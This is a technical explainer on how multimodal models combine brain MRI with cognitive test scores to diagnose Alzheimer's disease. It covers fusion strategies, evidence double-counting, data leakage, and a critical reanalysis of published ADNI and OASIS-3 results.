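A model receives an MRI scan as millions of brightness values and a cognitive assessment as a handful of numbers. The developer must convert both into a form one model can use, then choose where in the model to combine them. That choice affects how many patients the model needs for training, whether a clinician can trace a prediction back to the scan or the tests, what happens when a test is missing, and how confident the model becomes when the scan and the tests agree.

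### Preparing the scan and the scores

Scans from different machines differ in resolution, brightness and head position. Tanzi, Lian and Cavinato (2026), in *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, built a combined model for 881 ADNI participants and prepared each MRI scan in four steps:

1. Resample the scan so that every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, is a cube with 1 mm sides.
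2. Remove the skull and everything else outside the brain.
3. Correct the bias field, a gradual drift in brightness across the image.
4. Shift, rotate, stretch and shear the brain to fit a standard template, so that a given position is roughly the same anatomy in everyone.

Most developers also standardise the brightness and shrink the image. In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) reduced each scan to a cube of 128 voxels a side, about 2.1 million values.

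One option is to give these values to a 3D convolutional network. It slides small blocks of weights, called filters, through the scan, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as a boundary between tissue and fluid. Later layers combine these patterns over larger regions. The last layer of the network that Brima and colleagues used condenses the scan into 128 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers mean, because training adjusts the weights that produce them until they help to predict the diagnosis.

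The other option is to measure the anatomy first. FreeSurfer, a standard program, divides the brain into regions and reports their volumes, surface areas and cortical thickness. Newer programs such as FastSurfer do this much faster with neural networks. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026) examines two ways of calculating a region's volume. Hard volumetry assigns each voxel to its most likely region, whereas soft volumetry adds up each voxel's probability of belonging to the region, so a voxel with a 60% chance of being hippocampus adds 0.6 of a voxel to the hippocampal volume. The difference matters most for small structures, where a large share of voxels lie on a border.

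Networks that read the whole scan have little advantage over regional measurements when the dataset is small. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza et al., 2026) compares several such networks with a linear model that uses 178 FreeSurfer measurements. All the models were trained on 1,453 ADNI participants to distinguish CN, MCI and AD. The most elaborate network had the highest AUC in ADNI and in six of seven outside cohorts, but its lead was statistically significant in only one. The researchers suspect that the networks had too few scans. When they trained the models to estimate age from 62,890 scans, the best networks had an average error one to two years lower than the linear model's. A developer with 1,500 patients can therefore start from regional measurements and lose little accuracy, and a radiologist can check those measurements against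 the image.

Test scores need a much smaller model than scans do. Brima and colleagues passed seven clinical variables, including the MMSE, age and education, through a two-layer network with about 9,500 weights, which outputs 64 numbers. A logistic regression would need only one weight per variable for each diagnosis.

### Joining the raw inputs

In early fusion, a single model receives all the inputs together. This works well when the inputs share one voxel grid. The network in *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) takes a scan and three maps that give each voxel's probability of being grey matter, white matter or fluid. It processes these four volumes as parallel channels, much as an image network processes red, green and blue. The model is "multi-modal" only in a loose sense, because the maps come from the same scan and are not a second measurement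 of the patient.

An MMSE score has no position in the brain, so to combine it with a scan at the input, a developer would have to fill an extra cube the size of the scan with the same score, such as 25, repeated 2.1 million times. Brima and colleagues argue against joining scans and scores at this stage because one network would have to learn two very different kinds of structure, and the much larger scan could dominate early training. Such a network would also need a lot of data, it would be hard to tell how much the scan and the tests each contributed to its answer, and someone would have to make up a value for any missing test.

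Most of these objections disappear if the developer measures the anatomy first. The 178 measurements and seven clinical variables then form a table with 185 columns, which a logistic regression can handle. Each column's weight is visible, but because neighbouring brain regions shrink together, the model may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Missing test scores still have to be filled in.

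### Joining the learned features

Most current networks use intermediate fusion. One part of the network condenses the scan into a list of numbers *s*, another condenses the scores into a list *t*, and a final classifier receives both. The simplest method is concatenation, which places the lists end to end:

p = softmax(W(s, t) + b)

Here the model learns the weights W and b, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. In the network of Brima and colleagues, *s* has 128 numbers and *t* has 64, so the classifier receives 192. The single layer in the formula can only add the evidence from the two lists. Brima and colleagues put another layer before it, which lets the effect of a test score depend on the scan. For example, an MMSE of 26 could count for more when the hippocampus is small.

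Cross-attention aims to make that dependence explicit. The model turns the scan into a query q, and each test score j into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It compares the query with every key and uses the results as weights:

aⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

z = q + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The number d is the length of the query, and the classifier receives z. For example, if the comparisons give values of 2 for delayed recall, 1 for the MMSE and 0 for a drawing test, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another patient's scan would produce a different query and therefore different weights.

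Cross-attention can use the scan to weight the test scores only if there are several scores to choose from. In Brima and colleagues' version, the tests supply a single vector, and a softmax over one item always returns 1, so the scan cannot change how much weight the tests receive. The step only adds a transformed copy of the test vector to the scan vector. In their comparison, concatenation and cross-attention performed almost identically at telling CN, MCI and AD apart in ADNI, with AUCs of 0.850 and 0.855.

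Concatenation and cross-attention both need patients who have a scan and test scores, and cross-attention usually has more weights to learn. Both are hard to inspect because the 192 numbers don't correspond to named features. Attention weights show which scores the model used for a patient, but not whether those scores moved the prediction towards or away from AD. If a test is missing, concatenation needs a substitute value, whereas cross-attention can leave that score out if each score has its own key.

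### Joining the final predictions

In late fusion, each source has its own complete model, and only the models' predictions are combined. An early study, from 2018, used this method to tell MCI from normal cognition in 386 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) database, which pools records from US research centres. Several networks processed MRI slices, and a vote among them gave one MRI prediction. One small network used the MMSE score and another used Logical Memory, the story-recall test. A majority vote of the three predictions was right 90.9% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

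A majority vote among separate MRI, MMSE and Logical Memory models ignores how confident each model is. If the MRI and MMSE models each give MCI a 51% probability, they outvote a Logical Memory model that gives normal cognition a 99% probability. The two cognitive tests also have two of the three votes, so the scan affects the result only when they disagree. The diagnoses were probably based partly on similar tests, so circularity may also inflate the accuracy.

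A weighted average keeps the confidence:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

A weighted average combines the probabilities from separate models, using weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. If the tests have a weight of 0.7 and give an 80% chance of AD, and the scan has a weight of 0.3 and gives 40%, the combined probability is 0.56 + 0.12 = 68%. Tanzi and colleagues used this formula for four models based on MRI, tau PET, regional measurements and blood tests. They fixed the weights in advance, giving 0.55 to their strongest model, which used the table of regional and blood measurements, and 0.15 to each of the others. When they let an algorithm learn the weights instead, it chose similar values and the result did not improve.

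A large network can nearly memorise its training scans, so its predictions for those patients look almost perfect. Learning the weights from those predictions gives the network too much influence. Tanzi and colleagues avoided this with out-of-fold predictions. They divided the patients into five groups and made predictions for each group using models trained on the other four.

Late fusion needs relatively little data, and in principle the MRI model can also learn from people who never took the tests. The combined result is easy to inspect because each source's probability is visible. If a test is missing, the system can drop its term and rescale the remaining weights, which in the example leaves the scan's 40%. The drawback is that the weights are fixed, so a blurred scan counts as much as a sharp one, and an MMSE taken in a patient's second language counts as much as one taken in the first.

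Some systems feed predictions from the scan into a second model alongside other features. In *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment*, a 3D network reduces each scan to two scores, one for how impaired the person appears, from 0 to 2, and one for how likely Alzheimer's is to be the cause if the person has dementia. CatBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, then combines both scores with the clinical data. The trees can learn how much weight to give the scan scores in different cases, and a clinician can still see what the scan contributed.

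### Counting the same evidence twice

A model can also combine scan and test results using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds of disease by how many times more likely each result is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose 20% of the people who visit a clinic have the disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. If an abnormal scan is four times as likely in people with the disease, the odds for someone with an abnormal scan are 4 to 4, or 50%. If that person also does badly on a memory test, and this result is six times as likely in people with the disease, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

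The second multiplication is valid only if the scan and test results are independent once we know whether a person has the disease. But among people without Alzheimer's, those with an abnormal scan are often more likely to fail the test, because conditions such as LATE can cause both. The test then repeats some of the scan's evidence. If the test multiplies the odds by only 2.5 once the scan is known, the odds become 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

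The same calculation can be done by counting people. The figures below are invented to fit the example:

| Finding | With the disease (200) | Without it (800) | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Abnormal test | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Both, if independent | 96 | 16 | 86% |
| Both, if the evidence overlaps | 100 | 40 | 71% |

A model that assumes independence predicts that 16 people without the disease will have two abnormal results, but 40 do. It gives all 140 people with two abnormal results an 86% probability of disease, but only 100 of them (71%) have it. Counting overlapping evidence twice therefore makes a combined model overconfident about patients whose results agree, where its answer seems safest. These patients still rank highest, so the model's AUC would hardly reveal the problem.

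The size of the error depends on how the model combines its sources. Multiplying the outputs of separately built models assumes independence. A model trained on both sources together can learn to give overlapping evidence less weight. In this example, a logistic regression would learn to give the abnormal test about half its usual weight for patients with an abnormal scan, provided that its formula let the weight of one result depend on the other. That reduction would suit only the population the model was trained on, and a clinic with many patients over 80 would probably have more LATE and need a larger one. A weighted average errs in the opposite direction here, giving too low a probability. The scan alone gives 50% and the test alone gives 60%, so an average can never exceed 60%, although the correct figure is 71%.

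### When one source crowds out the other

Training both parts of a network together can leave one of them poorly trained. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, studied why the best single-source network sometimes beats a combined one that has more information. They proved that, in a small, simplified network with two inputs and artificial data, joint training can produce useful features from only some of the inputs. The network learns from the inputs that happen to match its random starting weights better, so it can fail to learn from a useful source by chance. They illustrated the result with pictures and text about products, not medical records.

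A strong source can make this worse because of how training works. Suppose a yes-or-no model adds a score from the scan to a score from the tests and converts the sum into a probability p. After each patient, training corrects the scan's score in proportion to p − y, where y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for anyone else. If the tests already give a patient with AD a probability of 0.95, the size of this difference is only 0.05. If the tests were uninformative and the probability were 0.5, it would be ten times as large. The part of the network that processes the scan therefore receives little correction and learns slowly, even if it could have found useful shrinkage.

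Cognitive scores are especially likely to dominate in ADNI because they helped to define the labels. In the study by Brima and colleagues, the MMSE was the most influential of the seven clinical variables. The small network that used only those variables had an AUC of 0.879 in the three-way task, compared with 0.764 for the scan alone. Both combined models scored slightly below the clinical variables alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so adding the scan may not have done any harm, but it did not measurably help. The image part of Nicolae and Mocanu's model did little better than chance after training alongside cognitive scores, which may be another case of the scores dominating.

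A developer can prevent the competition by training the MRI part on its own and freezing its weights before adding the scores. The final classifier may still give the scan little weight, but the scan's features will be as good as the data allow. If the parts are trained jointly, testing the MRI part alone afterwards, as Nicolae and Mocanu did, shows whether this has weakened it.

### Matching images with tables

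Contrastive alignment uses the table to train the image part of the model. For a batch of 32 patients, the model compares every scan with every row of the table, which gives 1,024 pairs. It is trained to make each scan's code closer to its own patient's row than to the other 31 rows, and each row closer to its own patient's scan than to the other 31 scans. This stage doesn't need diagnoses. The developer can then train a classifier on the image codes alone, so a clinic can use the model without the table. Nicolae and Mocanu found that when they trained the classifier and the matching together from the start, the classifier dominated and the matching stayed at chance, so they did 8 to 10 rounds of matching first.

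The method depends on what the table contains. Hager (2023) introduced it for images and tables in *Best of Both Worlds*, using heart scans and 120 clinical features from 40,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict heart attacks and coronary artery disease. Features describing size and shape mattered far more than the others during the matching. This fits Nicolae and Mocanu's result that brain volumes trained the image part of their model better than cognitive scores did.

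Hager also found that adding the true diagnosis to the table as an extra column improved the predictions, whereas Nicolae and Mocanu got worse results with columns that nearly revealed the diagnosis. One possible reason for the difference is that Hager's table had 120 other columns, many of them about anatomy, while Nicolae and Mocanu's had only four scores. Nicolae and Mocanu's result could also be due to chance.

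### Training with inputs dropped at random

Missing inputs are common even in research. Yu, Mulholland and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 66 studies of combined models and found that about 80% of those based on scans and clinical records used ADNI. An and Jang (2026), in *CoPoE*, sorted ADNI's data into MRI, genetic data, fluid tests and clinical records, and only 1,292 of the 3,318 people they used (39%) had all four. A developer who required complete records would lose the other 61%.

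The usual remedy is to hide inputs at random during training. The network might receive a patient's scan and scores in one round and only the scan in the next, and it must predict the same diagnosis each time, so it learns to handle missing inputs. The rounds without scores also force the MRI part of the network to learn, because the scores can't reduce the prediction error used to update it.

An and Jang combined this with a fusion rule that needs no substitute values. Each source provides an estimate μ and a precision λ, which is high when the source is confident. Starting from a neutral estimate of 0 with precision λ₀, the combined result is:

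λ = λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + …

μ = (λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + …) / λ

A missing source drops out of both sums. If λ₀ is 1, the scan gives an estimate of 2 with precision 1, and the clinical records give an estimate of 2 with precision 2, then the combined estimate is 6/4 = 1.5. Without the records it is 2/2 = 1, which is closer to neutral. A side branch of the model does fill gaps with zeros, so the full system still uses some placeholders.

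The rule adds the sources' precisions even when the sources overlap. If the records only repeated information from the scan, the total precision would still rise from 2 to 4. Training can reduce each source's precision to compensate, but the model computes each precision from that source alone, so it cannot lower it only in the cases where another source repeats the evidence. An and Jang do not treat these internal precisions as reliable measures of uncertainty.

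The clinical records excluded the MMSE, the CDR and similar tests to avoid circularity. The study withheld inputs to test the model on all 15 possible combinations of the four data sources, using a test group of 200 people with complete data. The AUC was 0.699 with the scan alone, 0.708 with the clinical records alone, 0.790 with both and 0.858 with all four sources. The model had the highest AUC of nine methods in 12 of the 15 combinations. All nine trained with randomly hidden inputs, so the comparison does not show how much hiding inputs during training helped.

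The researchers also chose which inputs to withhold, whereas clinics lose inputs for reasons related to the patient. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to finish a test or lie still in a scanner. The missing result is then a sign of disease, but a model trained only on random gaps will not have learned to use it. Tanzi and colleagues filled gaps in the blood data, which 19% of their participants lacked, with the median value and added a column recording whether each result was real. That column lets a model learn from the gaps, but it can lead to wrong predictions in a hospital where tests are missing for other reasons.

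### What brain foundation models change

A foundation model learns general features from a large collection of scans, mostly without diagnoses, before a developer adapts it to a task. In one common method, masked autoencoding, most of each scan is hidden and the network learns to reconstruct the missing parts. Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues hid 75% of each image and used 69,878 scans, mainly from UK Biobank. They then trained one version to outline 39 brain regions as well, and that version gave the best age estimates in their study.

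In a combined model, the main benefit of a pretrained MRI part is that the developer can freeze it and train only a small classifier on its output and the test scores, which takes far fewer labelled patients. Because the MRI part is already trained, the cognitive scores cannot interfere with its learning.

How much this helps varies with the foundation model. *RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) compared three of them at telling 552 people with AD dementia from 552 controls in NACC. With a simple classifier on frozen features, BrainIAC had an AUC of 0.721 and Neuro-JEPA had 0.925. Retraining the whole network raised these to 0.793 and 0.938. A larger version of Neuro-JEPA was no better than the standard one. In a second cohort with only 226 people, where the task was to detect any impairment, the AUCs with frozen features were 0.746 for BrainIAC and 0.683 for Neuro-JEPA. This ranking is uncertain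 because results varied by about 0.1 between random splits of the data. In the comparison described earlier, foundation models also did not clearly beat the linear model with 178 measurements at diagnosing AD.

Pretraining can also make testing less reliable. Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues left BrainIAC out of their Alzheimer's comparison because its pretraining data included several of the cohorts they planned to test on. Even if pretraining used no diagnoses, a network may handle scans it has already seen better than new ones. Developers therefore need to check which datasets were used in pretraining, as well as their own split of the data.

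Deng (2026), in *How can we…use AI for the early detection of neurodegenerative diseases?*, describes SAM-Brain3D, a foundation model trained on 66,280 pairs of images and outlines from 4,451 cases, with an add-on that combines scans with other patient data. The add-on cannot be trained on or used for people with incomplete data, such as those missing a test. It also performs poorly when one diagnosis is much more common than another, and it can then have high accuracy but a poor AUC.

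Foundation models can at least be made easier to inspect. Zhang and Tang divided each brain into up to 15 groups of regions, passed each group through the frozen network separately and added up the results. A clinician could then see how much each group contributed to the final score, for example whether the temporal lobe or the ventricles raised it. The best version had an AUC of 0.848 in NACC, about 0.09 below the retrained whole-brain network. Zhang and Tang used only scans, but a developer could add the test scores as another term in the sum, which would show how much of each patient's result came from the scan.

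## Testing whether the combination is more accurate than its parts

A combined model's 92% accuracy justifies collecting both scans and tests only if a model given the tests alone is clearly less accurate on the same people. To find out, a developer splits the data by person, trains an MRI-only model and a tests-only model to the same standard as the combined one, compares the models' predictions for each patient, and repeats the comparison in a cohort not used in training. Skipping any of these steps can produce an apparent gain in accuracy that disappears in a clinic.

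### Splitting by person

One MRI scan gives a two-dimensional network 90 or more slices to train on, and neighbouring slices look almost identical. If a developer shuffles all the slices and sets 20% aside for testing, the chance that a test slice comes from a person with no slices in the training set is effectively zero (about 0.2⁸⁹ with 90 slices per person). The network can then classify test slices correctly by matching the shape of a person's ventricles to the diagnosis given for that person in training, which does not work for a new patient.

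In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, the same slice-based network was 99.19% accurate when the data were split by slice and 79.25% accurate when they were split by person. The test group in the split by person had only 53 people, and the network classified 42 of them correctly, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 88%. Even at 88%, its error rate would be about 15 times the rate measured with the split by slice. Heat maps of the network's decisions highlighted borders and background areas under both splits.

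According to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), Wen and colleagues reviewed studies that applied convolutional networks to Alzheimer's MRI and found possible data leakage in more than half of them. Yağış and colleagues tested four datasets of brain scans from people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease and found that randomly splitting the data by slice inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55%.

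Repeat visits cause a milder version of the problem. If a volunteer has three yearly scans and the developer assigns each scan at random, 96% of test scans come from someone with another scan in the training set. Clinical data can identify a person just as well. Brima and colleagues used seven clinical variables that were either fixed for life or recorded at the first visit, so every record from the same volunteer contains the same seven values. If they had split the data by visit, a small network could have memorised the diagnosis that went with each combination of age, schooling and first-visit scores. They split by person, which prevents this.

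Researchers can also measure how much a leak matters. The eye-disease audit tested its models separately on patients whose other eye was in the training set and on new patients. A developer of an Alzheimer's model could do the same with repeat visits. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) trained the same four networks twice, on splits matched for group size and number of each tumour type, so that the main difference was whether one patient's slices could appear in both the training and test sets. It compared the networks' rankings as well as their scores, because a leak can change which model seems best. It also describes earlier work that traced copies of the same images across redistributed MRI collections. Splitting by person within each collection would miss those copies.

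### Training fair competitors

The combined model and the models that use only MRI or only cognitive tests should be trained on data from the same people and use the same network components where possible. Developers should also tune each model equally thoroughly. If they refine the combined model for weeks but run the others once on default settings, any difference in accuracy will mostly reflect the extra tuning.

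A neural network is not always the most accurate model for a short table of scores, so a plain logistic regression is worth adding to the comparison. A model given only age, sex and education is also worth adding, because it shows how accurate a system can be without examining the patient.

Comparing a combined model with accuracies published in other papers is no substitute for testing it against these competitors. *Inclusion of Neuropsychological Scores in Atrophy Models Improves Diagnostic Classification*, an early argument for combining from 2015, relies partly on such comparisons. The best MRI-only result in its survey came from a study by Klöppel and colleagues in which autopsy or biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis for some groups of patients. Cleaner labels could explain that result as easily as a better method. *A systematic analysis of diagnostic performance for Alzheimer's disease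 using structural MRI*, a 2022 review of 101 MRI studies, found that reported accuracy varied with the dataset, the kind of model and the method of cross-validation. Any of these could account for a five-point gap between two papers.

Two easy checks help to interpret any gain. One is to repeat the scan swap from the toy study on the test patients, without retraining. The other is to repeat the training with different random starting weights and, separately, with different random splits of the data. The tumour researchers did this for two of their networks, so they can distinguish the effect of a lucky split from that of a lucky training run.

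### Comparing the models on the same people

Most papers give each model its own 95% interval and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. This wastes information because it ignores whether the models get the same patients right. Only patients on whom the models disagree help show which model is better, since the rest are classified correctly by every model or incorrectly by every model.

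Suppose 400 people take part in a test. The model with test scores alone is right about 320 of them (80%) and the combined model about 336 (84%). Taken separately, the intervals are 76.1% to 83.9% and 80.4% to 87.6%, which overlap. Whether the four-point gain is convincing depends on how often the models disagreed:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the combined model right | 23 | 58 |
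| Only the test-score model right | 7 | 42 |
| Gain in accuracy | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 1.3 to 6.7 points | −0.9 to 8.9 points |

With few disagreements the gain is clear despite the overlapping intervals. With many, it could be luck.

The same idea works for AUC. The developer draws a random sample of the test patients, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs on that sample and records the difference. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the paired interval. Each draw should pick people rather than scans, because treating one volunteer's four scans as four independent cases makes the interval too narrow.

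Choosing a favourable threshold can also reverse a conclusion. In *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* (2026), a network trained from scratch on OASIS scans seemed best at telling MCI from AD after the researchers tuned the thresholds, but by AUC this was its weakest task. In *Multiscale structural mapping of Alzheimer's disease neurodegeneration* (2022), a new set of MRI measures raised sensitivity by 12 points but lowered specificity by 7, and the researchers hesitated to call this an improvement. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, the new measures would find 12 more patients and cause 63 more false alarms.

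The final step is to test every model, both combined and single-source, in another cohort without retraining, using the original data's rules for scaling and filling in missing values. MRI models can do well in this test on the easy task of separating AD from CN. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* (2026) describes a classifier trained on North American scans that still separated the two groups well in a Chinese cohort. But one model's good result in a new cohort does not show that adding a source helps there, because that requires a comparison with the single-source models in the same cohort.

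### The favourable evidence

The broadest case for combining kinds of data is the review of 66 studies by Yu and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in March 2026. They searched six databases, finishing in November 2025, and screened 4,388 records after removing duplicates. Studies qualified if they used at least two kinds of data on Alzheimer's, MCI or a related dementia and reported a measure of performance. The selection is hard to retrace because the exclusions given in the text leave 115 studies, not 66.

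Their abstract states that multimodal models "consistently outperformed single-modal baselines". Mean accuracy for diagnosis in ADNI was 92.5% across three studies, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The table that reports this mean lists the same 26 references beside every ADNI task, so a reader cannot tell which three studies it comes from. For studies on researchers' own data, the mean was 96%, also across three studies.

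The collection is also less uniform than the entry rules imply. Several of the listed models used only structural MRI, and one detected Alzheimer's in mice from electrical recordings, with 99.4% accuracy. The best input combination listed for ADNI diagnosis is MRI measurements with neuropsychological tests. One study with these inputs reported more than 98% accuracy in telling CN, MCI and AD apart. Yu and colleagues suspect that the lack of external validation inflated this result, and label circularity probably also inflated it.

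Yu and colleagues rated every study with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests:

| What the rating covers | High risk of bias | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| How the study chose its patients | 61% | |
| How the model ran and where the threshold lay | 20% | 76% |
| How the study established the true answer | 0% | 76% |
| Timing, and whether every patient completed the study | | 85% |

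The zero is surprising because many of these models take cognitive scores as inputs and use clinical diagnoses as the reference standard, and those diagnoses can depend on the same scores. The ratings probably did not count this circularity as a flaw in the standard. An "unclear" rating means that the paper left out information needed to make a judgment, and most studies did not report how they set the threshold.

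By the review's rules of thumb, an AUC from cross-validation within one dataset is typically 0.05 to 0.15 higher than one from an outside cohort, and accuracies from small or tightly controlled datasets are some 10% to 20% higher than those from large, mixed ones. Many of the studies did not report whether they kept each participant's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reported figures are "upper-bound estimates", and in their discussion they soften "consistently" to "generally".

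So the review does not settle whether combining helps. It shows that researchers who build combined models usually report that these are more accurate. Researchers may have been less likely to publish when their combined model was less accurate than test scores alone, and averaging published accuracies cannot correct for that. The average difference between combined and single-source models on the same patients would be more informative than the review's means, but the review does not report it.

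### A matched comparison in two cohorts

Brima and colleagues (September 2026) came closer to the procedure above than most studies. They took 6,479 scans with matching clinical records from ADNI and split them by person into 5,174 for training, 714 for tuning and 591 for testing. They then applied the finished models to 1,703 records from OASIS-3.

They built four models. One received only the clinical data: age, sex, education, APOE4 status, the MMSE and two timed tests, one of matching digits to symbols and one of connecting numbers and letters in alternating order. Another received only the scan. The two combined models joined the same network parts by concatenation or by cross-attention. They trained each of the four separately on the three-way choice between CN, MCI and AD and on each pair of diagnoses. These are the AUCs for ADNI, with 95% intervals:

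| ADNI | Clinical data alone | MRI alone | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN, MCI or AD | 0.879 (0.858–0.899) | 0.764 (0.736–0.791) | 0.850 (0.826–0.873) | 0.855 (0.834–0.878) |
| CN or AD | 0.999 (0.996–1.000) | 0.939 (0.912–0.961) | 1.000 (0.999–1.000) | 0.999 (0.997–1.000) |
| CN or MCI | 0.903 (0.877–0.927) | 0.754 (0.711–0.792) | 0.886 (0.859–0.912) | 0.864 (0.832–0.893) |
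| MCI or AD | 0.837 (0.787–0.882) | 0.601 (0.532–0.661) | 0.835 (0.784–0.879) | 0.861 (0.816–0.902) |

MRI alone was the weakest on every task. Clinical data alone matched or slightly outperformed both combined models, except on MCI against AD, where the cross-attention model scored 0.024 higher. The intervals of the three models that used clinical data overlap on every task. Brima and colleagues published no paired intervals, so small real differences in either direction remain possible. They also don't say whether they kept each person's scans together when they resampled the test set. If they didn't, the published intervals could be too narrow.

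Nearly perfect AUCs for CN against AD are a warning sign, because the MMSE helped to define both groups. Brima and colleagues acknowledge that the MMSE may be so close to the diagnosis that it adds little about the disease itself. Their labelling may also have widened the accuracy gap between the scan and the tests. Their appendix lists the target as the diagnosis at the first visit, but the scans come from many visits. If they assigned the labels this way, someone who entered ADNI with MCI and later developed dementia would have later scans labelled "MCI" despite a visibly shrunken brain. Such labels would penalise the MRI model but not the clinical one.

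The order changed in OASIS-3:

| OASIS-3 | Clinical data alone | MRI alone | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN, MCI or AD | 0.798 (0.780–0.815) | 0.910 (0.899–0.921) | 0.909 (0.896–0.923) | 0.874 (0.859–0.889) |
| CN or AD | 0.875 (0.846–0.901) | 0.876 (0.829–0.915) | 0.856 (0.824–0.887) | 0.886 (0.858–0.911) |
| CN or MCI | 0.563 (0.480–0.640) | 0.671 (0.631–0.708) | 0.565 (0.471–0.654) | 0.574 (0.490–0.654) |
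| MCI or AD | 0.791 (0.728–0.846) | 0.567 (0.501–0.635) | 0.788 (0.726–0.847) | 0.806 (0.746–0.860) |

The largest drop was in telling CN from MCI, where the clinical model fell from 0.903 to 0.563, which is compatible with guessing. OASIS-3 tracked diagnoses with the CDR and a different set of tests. A model that had partly learned how ADNI sorts its volunteers would fail in this way. But Brima and colleagues point out that the cohorts also differ in recruitment, scanners and available variables, so no single cause is certain.

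Across both cohorts, the concatenation model's AUC was within 0.02 of the clinical model's on all six pairwise tasks. This held both where the clinical model was excellent and where it was close to guessing, even though the MRI model did better on the latter tasks. The simplest explanation is that the network took nearly all its information from the clinical data.

### Why MRI's lead in OASIS-3 is doubtful

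Brima and colleagues describe imaging as the weakest single source in one cohort and the strongest in the other. This claim depends on the three-way AUC of 0.910, which is higher than all three of the MRI model's pairwise AUCs (0.876, 0.671 and 0.567).

That is odd, because the three-way AUC should roughly follow from the pairwise AUCs. AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of people, so the AUC for telling one diagnosis from the other two is an average of two pairwise AUCs, weighted by group size. Brima and colleagues define the three-way AUC as the mean of three such figures. Calculated this way from the pairwise results, it is about 0.73 for the MRI model and 0.68 to 0.70 for the other three models, far below their published 0.798 to 0.909. In ADNI, the same calculation comes within 0.05 of the published value for all four models.

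Part of the gap could arise because the three-way and pairwise models are separately trained networks. The reported AUC may also come from a different averaging method than the one the paper describes. Some software pools the probabilities for all diagnoses before calculating a single AUC, and in a cohort where 78% of records are CN, pooling raises the score of a model that favours CN. A model that gave every person the same probabilities, 78% CN, 17% MCI and 5% AD, would score about 0.86 on the pooled measure but 0.5 on the one the paper describes. Brima and colleagues have made their code public, so others can check.

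The pairwise results are more modest. The MRI model was better than the others at separating CN from MCI, much worse at separating MCI from AD, and equal to them at separating CN from AD.

Accuracy in OASIS-3 looks better than it is, too. Brima and colleagues report micro F1, which equals accuracy when each record has exactly one diagnosis. OASIS-3 contributed 1,323 CN, 295 MCI and 85 AD records, so always guessing the larger group does well:

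| OASIS-3 accuracy | Always guess the largest group | Clinical data alone | MRI alone | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN, MCI or AD | 0.777 | 0.622 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.746 |
| CN or AD | 0.940 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.904 |
| CN or MCI | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.815 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| MCI or AD | 0.776 | 0.407 | 0.776 | 0.504 | 0.411 |

No model beat guessing on either of the two harder pairs. The MRI model matched guessing on MCI against AD, and with an AUC of only 0.567, it may have labelled almost everyone as MCI. On the three-way task, MRI alone and concatenation beat guessing by 3 to 4 points, a small but probably real gain.

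The clinical model classified only 41% of the MCI and AD records correctly, but its AUC of 0.791 shows that it ranked them fairly well. Its threshold came from ADNI, where the mix of diagnoses is different, so correcting for the difference could recover some of the lost accuracy.

Differences in threshold probably also explain most of the best result for combining in ADNI, a 14-point gain in accuracy at telling MCI from AD. Cross-attention was right 83.7% of the time and the clinical model 69.7%, with intervals that do not overlap. But the two models' AUCs are close, and always answering "MCI" would be right about 71% of the time, slightly more often than the clinical model.

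### What the explanations add

Brima and colleagues examined which inputs influenced the models. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and integrated gradients, which moves the inputs step by step from a neutral value to the patient's own and adds up the changes in the output. The MMSE ranked first with both methods, in both ADNI and OASIS-3. The two methods' rankings of the seven variables agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in OASIS-3, where 1 would mean an identical order. A low MMSE pushed the prediction strongly towards AD and a high one towards CN. The MMSE had little effect on predictions of MCI, where age and the digit-matching test had more influence.

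This agreement shows that the MMSE's dominance is not an artifact of one method. Both methods describe the same network, trained on the same labels, so their agreement does not establish that the network should weight the MMSE so heavily.

The regions highlighted in the heat maps of the scans changed with the model and the cohort, and so did the predictions. In the three ADNI examples, the MRI model classified the CN person correctly but labelled the people with MCI and AD as CN. Both combined models classified the people with MCI and AD correctly but labelled the CN person as MCI. In the three OASIS-3 examples, both combined models labelled everyone as AD. Six people are too few to measure how unstable the maps are, and Brima and colleagues did not calculate how much the maps overlapped. Still, a radiologist could not treat such a map as a fixed account of how the system reads scans.

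### The patients whom the scan misses

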